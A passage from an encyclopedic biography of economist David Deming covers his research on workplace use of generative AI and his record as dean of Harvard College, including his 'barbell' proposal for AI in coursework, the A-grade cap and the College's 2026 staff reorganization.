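A year later Deming and his survey co-authors found that such records differed considerably from one another and from workers' own answers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* they used O*NET to show each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI regularly helped with. They compared the answers with the records of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

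Bick and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to how the software assigns chats to tasks. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract, the software can identify the editing but usually not the user's occupation. It may file the chat under "Edit written materials or documents," although O*NET treats such editing as part of drafting legal documents. The software put more than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in that category, but only 2.4 percent of workers have occupations for which O*NET lists it. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat records, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

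This is a convincing criticism of using chat records to work out which occupations use AI. It does less to weaken the broader findings of *How People Use ChatGPT*, such as the importance of writing. The survey also leaves out tasks beyond the top ten and any AI that people don't notice they are using.

In the same survey data, AI use is "widespread but shallow." More than 20 percent of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent do in only about one in six. Rates range from 87 percent among computer research scientists to 5 percent among animal caretakers. No single task has a rate above 70 percent.

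Exposure scores, which predict how far AI could affect each occupation, explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited computer skills. The scores also can't explain why some accountants use AI and others don't. Experience may be part of the reason, since people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks. If so, use within each occupation should keep growing.

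### Experiments on working with AI

Deming has also run experiments on who works well with AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Andrew Caplin, Deming and colleagues had people make judgments with and without an AI's help. Less able people gained more from the help. Among people of equal ability, those who better judged how often they were right gained more, presumably because they knew when to rely on the AI. The researchers estimated that AI would narrow the gaps in performance almost twice as much if everyone judged their own accuracy correctly.

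Even so, Deming told the Hoover Institution in February 2025 that he didn't really believe AI would reduce inequality. He thought it helped weaker workers with well-defined tasks, such as those in many experiments, but that capable people would gain more when they could use it however they liked. He cited two studies. That May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data from one of them, on scientists at a materials company. The other found that AI advice helped stronger entrepreneurs in Kenya and hurt weaker ones. This supports his view, but it is thin evidence for such a broad claim.

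*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (2025), by Weidmann, Yixian Xu and Deming, used AI agents to measure how well people lead. Each participant led a group of AI agents through a set of problems and also led several randomly assigned human teams, as in *Team Players*. The two results had a correlation of 0.81, so people who led the AI agents well usually led humans well too. Good leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. A test with AI agents is much cheaper than assembling human teams, but the evidence so far comes from short laboratory problems.

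### Young workers and jobs

Deming doesn't expect AI to take everyone's job. He told Davis that if AI eliminates one kind of work, it will probably be back-office work in customer service, finance and billing. He expected firms to adopt AI faster in the next recession, when competition would force them to change. He was also wary of rules that might slow their experiments.

In his *Forked Lightning* post "Shorting the AI jobs apocalypse" (September 2, 2025), Deming was optimistic about graduates, presenting turbulent times as an opportunity for well-educated and ambitious young people.

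A week earlier, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues had published less encouraging evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Using records from the payroll company ADP, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. If firms are hiring fewer young people, Deming would be wrong about them as a group, though he could still be right about the most ambitious graduates.

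The payroll result depends on which occupations count as exposed to AI. Bick and colleagues warned in 2026 that several studies of jobs, including one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, measure exposure with chat records that are probably inaccurate for this purpose. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations. These studies cover an early stage of adoption. Even in the surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, fewer than half of workers in most American occupations used AI.

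## Dean of Harvard College since 2025

### Appointment and powers

Hopi Hoekstra, dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, announced on May 13, 2025 that Deming would be the next dean of Harvard College. He took over on July 1 from Rakesh Khurana, who had held the job for 11 years. Hoekstra praised Deming's knowledge of higher education policy and the connection with undergraduates he had built as a faculty dean of Kirkland House. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, said that Deming's research addressed core questions in education and that he himself had learned from it, the Harvard Gazette reported.

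When Harvard College went back to requiring test scores from applicants in April 2024, before Deming became dean, it cited a working paper he had co-written, according to Harvard Magazine's *David Deming Announced as Harvard College Dean*. The paper had found that the tests help identify promising students at high schools with fewer resources.

The dean sets priorities for undergraduates' academic work, student life and discipline, and reports to Hoekstra. Professors control the curriculum, and grading rules can't change without a faculty vote. Deming told students who asked about divestment at a forum that Harvard's investments are also outside the dean's job (Harvard College, *January 2026 Open Forum*, 2026). In a report to the FAS dean, Harvard College (2001) placed undergraduate education outside the College's purview, along with admissions, financial aid and athletics. The Office of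 Undergraduate Education is now under the College dean, but the dean still has to persuade professors to change how they teach.

Deming thinks his research helps him understand what students struggle with and what employers want from new graduates. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *Deming brings a researcher's perspective to leadership role* (2025) that he tries to use it in the job where he can. In his first speech to incoming students, he talked about AI and life after graduation, whereas Khurana had used his in 2014 to warn freshmen against "material goals." One freshman told The Harvard Crimson that the AI part "dragged a little bit," though she liked the message overall.

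### From worry to a proposal

In February 2025, five months before he became dean, Deming told the Hoover Institution that AI was "such a crutch in education." He thought students found it useful for finishing assignments, but that the people who used it best already knew a subject deeply and could tell when the AI was wrong. He feared that students who relied on it too early would never acquire that knowledge, and he described the education system as too "sclerotic" to adapt quickly.

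In Forked Lightning's *Generative AI is a Black Mirror for Educators*, Deming pointed out that students could always cheat on take-home exams and papers, and that AI only made it easier and cheaper. His evidence was the fall in the share price of Chegg, an online homework-help company, after it reported that it was losing new customers to ChatGPT. That shows students switching from one source of answers to another, but not necessarily cheating more.

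In September 2025, Deming told the Gazette that "inaction isn't an option" on AI. He thought it unfair to expect any university to have a complete strategy less than three years after ChatGPT's release, but he wanted a College-wide approach soon that could accommodate both professors who banned AI and those who embraced it. In Harvard College's *Welcome Back* message to students in early 2026, he said he was working with the FAS on "guidelines and guardrails" for AI in the classroom and on limits on using devices there.

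Deming was still not ready to propose a standard AI policy that April. He acknowledged that far more students were probably using AI than the disciplinary system had caught, according to a Crimson report reposted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026). He thought it would be hard to write rules that suited both a huge introductory computer science course and an advanced English seminar.

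### The barbell approach

Deming proposed a "barbell" approach to AI on September 2, 2026, the first day of classes, in a message to students titled *Starting a New Year Together*. Professors would actively encourage AI where it could deepen learning. At the other extreme, they would "AI-proof" any assessment meant to show that a student had mastered the material, so that nobody could pass it by using AI.

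For large classes with take-home problem sets, he suggested basing more of the grade on in-person quizzes and other supervised work. He also wanted more "blue book" final exams, which students write by hand over three hours in an exam room. He argued that take-home exams and problem sets were no longer a sustainable way to measure mastery, and that when they are combined with unenforceable AI bans, honest students may fall behind classmates who ignore the ban. He compared supervised exams to the ropes with which Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens.

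For long papers and projects, which don't fit into a three-hour exam, Deming would "modestly suggest AI acceptance, or even encouragement." He wanted professors to stop trying to detect AI because the effort damages trust between them and their students. Students could instead show what they had learned by presenting the work or defending it aloud before classmates, teachers or clients.

Deming linked, as a model, to a blog post by Kyle Saunders, a political scientist at Colorado State University. Saunders tells students that using AI in papers is "encouraged" because, if he merely allowed it, they might worry that he would think less of their work. In return, they must disclose how they used it and take responsibility for the accuracy of the result. According to Jacobs in *Let students use AI to write their papers, says Harvard dean*, they must include which suggestions they accepted or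 rejected and how they checked the facts.

Deming described all this as "thoughts, not statements of policy." He wanted to have advisory guidelines by the end of the academic year, after consulting faculty, staff and students.

The part about exams resembles advice that Harvard's teaching center, the Derek Bok Center, was already giving. The center's *Designing Courses & Assignments in the Age of AI* lists take-home exams, problem sets and essays as work that AI can complete fluently without detection, and recommends redesigning assignments over policing them. The College had also added a required AI module to its first-year writing course in spring 2026 and introduced a chatbot that summer to advise incoming students on their schedules, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026).

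### Objections and his reply

Most of the criticism was about papers. Peter Gordon, a Harvard historian, warned that AI could discourage students from forming their own responses to art, literature and philosophy, and would worsen an existing decline in attention. Jacobs, citing the Crimson, reported that 35 percent of courses in the social sciences and 27 percent in the arts and humanities allow some AI use. Deming was therefore recommending something most professors in writing-heavy fields had decided against.

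They also had some reason to think AI was hurting their classes. Of the 463 FAS members who answered the Crimson's 2026 survey, two-thirds said AI had negatively affected their classes, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Nearly 90 percent had received work they knew or suspected was AI-generated. These are the impressions of people who chose to respond, not measurements of learning, but they suggest that bans alone weren't working, as Deming argued. In a separate survey that spring, more than a third of students admitted breaking a course's AI rules.

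The historian Jill Lepore went further in *Artificial Education* (2026), contrasting Deming's message with an August 2026 report by an MIT committee, which warned that many uses of AI "deprive students of the opportunity to learn." She wrote that Harvard's administration seemed "oblivious" to such concerns. That is unfair to Deming, who had been voicing the same concern since early 2025, but it is a more reasonable complaint about his message, which discussed grading at length and only briefly addressed how students learn to write.

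Anastasia Berg, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, objected to both ends of the barbell. In an interview for *This Year I Believe We Must Act* (Urundul and Binyamin, 2026), she argued that if professors can no longer assign work outside class, students lose hundreds or thousands of hours of reading, writing and thinking. In-class writing also takes time from lectures and discussion. Her objection to encouraging AI was that adults who use it well can do so because they spent decades developing their minds without it.

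Berg's last point is nearly what Deming told the Hoover Institution, and it is the hardest for him to answer. If using AI well depends on deep knowledge, and students gain much of that knowledge by writing papers, then letting them use AI for those papers could weaken the skill he wants them to have. An oral defense would catch a student who understood nothing, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether a student could have built the argument alone. Urundul and Binyamin cite a review which found that AI feedback moderately improved university students' writing, though getting comments on one's own draft is different from having AI write it.

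Some students objected too. Gabriel Sloan, a freshman whose classes all banned AI, said he preferred it that way. In *AI Is No Siren's Call*, Shlomchik (2026), an undergraduate, supported the quizzes, blue books and oral exams but defended the 20-page paper written without AI, because it makes students think about difficult ideas over a long period. Shlomchik accused Deming of putting fairness ahead of learning. In the message, though, Deming's point about honest students falling behind concerned exams and problem sets. The reason he gave for accepting AI in papers was that detection damages trust.

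At a student government meeting on September 27, a student described Deming's message as a call to embrace AI. Deming replied, "I'm not encouraging AI use. I'm not discouraging it either." He said that as dean he couldn't take a personal position on a technology that was spreading whether he liked it or not. This doesn't fit well with his message, which had proposed "actively encouraging" AI in some work, though only as a first thought.

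Deming called the College's approach "defensive" and predicted that the College would put more emphasis on writing, with assignments broken into stages, regular check-ins and oral exams to verify that the work was the student's own. He admitted that this would be "resource intensive." Fifteen-minute oral exams for a class of 200, for example, would take 50 hours.

The Harvard Crimson's *Deming Says Harvard Must "Move Faster" on AI* (2026) reported that he also expected the guidelines to be advisory. He imagined a "set of menus" for professors to choose from, with advice on enforcing an AI ban and on building AI into a course. The work would probably begin in a faculty committee on education policy. He didn't expect a vote of the full faculty, though that wasn't his decision. The College does not appear to have issued the guidelines by early December 2026. For now, the Office of Undergraduate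 Education requires professors to post their own AI policies on their course websites and leaves the content to them.

### Coursework and grades

AI is part of a broader effort to get students to take their courses more seriously. Deming has called the classroom "an almost sacred space" that has to compete with jobs, clubs and social media. He and Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, have worked with instructors to improve general education courses, first-year seminars and the first-year writing course. The College also opened its dining halls to professors, and nearly 400 of them ate more than 2,000 meals with students in the fall of 2025.

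Students do seem to be working harder. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analyzed about 130,000 course evaluations and 4,300 syllabi from the past three years and found that students reported spending more time on coursework, while professors increasingly restricted AI and devices. In one general education course on sleep, weekly work outside class rose from about two hours to nearly four. The analysis begins in fall 2023, almost two years before Deming became dean, so his leadership can't explain the whole change.

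The most disputed academic change came in May 2026, when the faculty voted to limit A grades to 20 percent of a class plus up to four more, starting in fall 2027. The cap would allow at most 24 A's in a class of 100 and six in a class of ten. Deming supported it, arguing that employers and graduate schools no longer learned much from Harvard transcripts. He said all the employers and admissions officers he and Claybaugh consulted were in favor. Nearly 85 percent of students who answered a student government survey opposed the cap.

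Students feared the cap would make them compete with one another. Deming called this a "logical error," because in a large class a study partner is very unlikely to be the person who takes your A, and you both learn more by working together. The argument is weaker for small seminars, although the four extra A's make the cap looser there. He has said the College would have to respond if the cap did make students more competitive. The policy is due for review by the end of its third year.

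In May 2026 Deming launched a podcast, "The Context Window," in which he asks accomplished guests about the detours in their careers. He does this partly to reassure students who think they must plan their whole lives in advance (Shugart, 2026, *Harvard College Dean Deming Launches Podcast*).

### Reorganizing the College

In the summer of 2025, as Deming took office, the College folded its separate offices for women, minority students and LGBTQ students into a new Office of Culture and Community. The office also runs programs on religion and programs for military veterans. Deming said the College would no longer, "as a matter of policy," direct students to offices according to their identity. He has repeatedly said that its support for those students hasn't changed, and he asked for patience while the College worked out the changes.

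A much larger reorganization followed in July 2026. The FAS, which includes the College, decided to centralize much of its administration and cut staff, reportedly by as much as a quarter. It was trying to close a structural deficit that its leaders put at $350 million and the Crimson later put at $365 million. One cause of the deficit was the federal tax on university endowments, which the economist David Laibson said had cost the FAS $100 million, according to the Harvard Independent.

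As part of that plan, Deming reorganized the College, which had about 300 employees. Harvard Magazine's *College Leaders Outline Overhaul Plan* describes a structure with five offices under the dean. The two new ones were a secretary of the College, responsible for discipline and academic integrity, and a freshman dean's office. Harvard had abolished an earlier freshman office in 2018, and Deming brought back its last head, Tom Dingman, to run the new one temporarily. He presented the cuts partly as a return to a smaller College that had worked well not long before.

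College staff also had to work on campus five days a week from September 2. Deming had held nine lunches with almost 100 employees while drawing up the plan. He defended the rule by saying that Harvard sells an "immersive residential experience" and that staff serve students less well over Zoom, and he promised flexibility about hours and family commitments. Carrie Barbash of the Harvard Union of Clerical and Technical Workers called it "disingenuous" to claim that students wanted more in-person contact, saying they usually chose to meet staff remotely when they could. She also said that administrators didn't understand how complex the work was. One staff member predicted that some work would not get done.

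By November Deming was conceding part of the criticism. He told the Crimson that about a third of the cuts in the FAS restructuring had fallen within the College, which he described as being in "preservation mode" (*Deming Says Future of Phillips Brooks House Faculty Director Position Remains Uncertain*, 2026). The changes affected 11 of the 23 positions at Phillips Brooks House, the College's public service center, though Deming said that many of those jobs had moved to other offices and that students were doing as much public service as before. He acknowledged that staff felt stretched and were entitled to expect more support from him.
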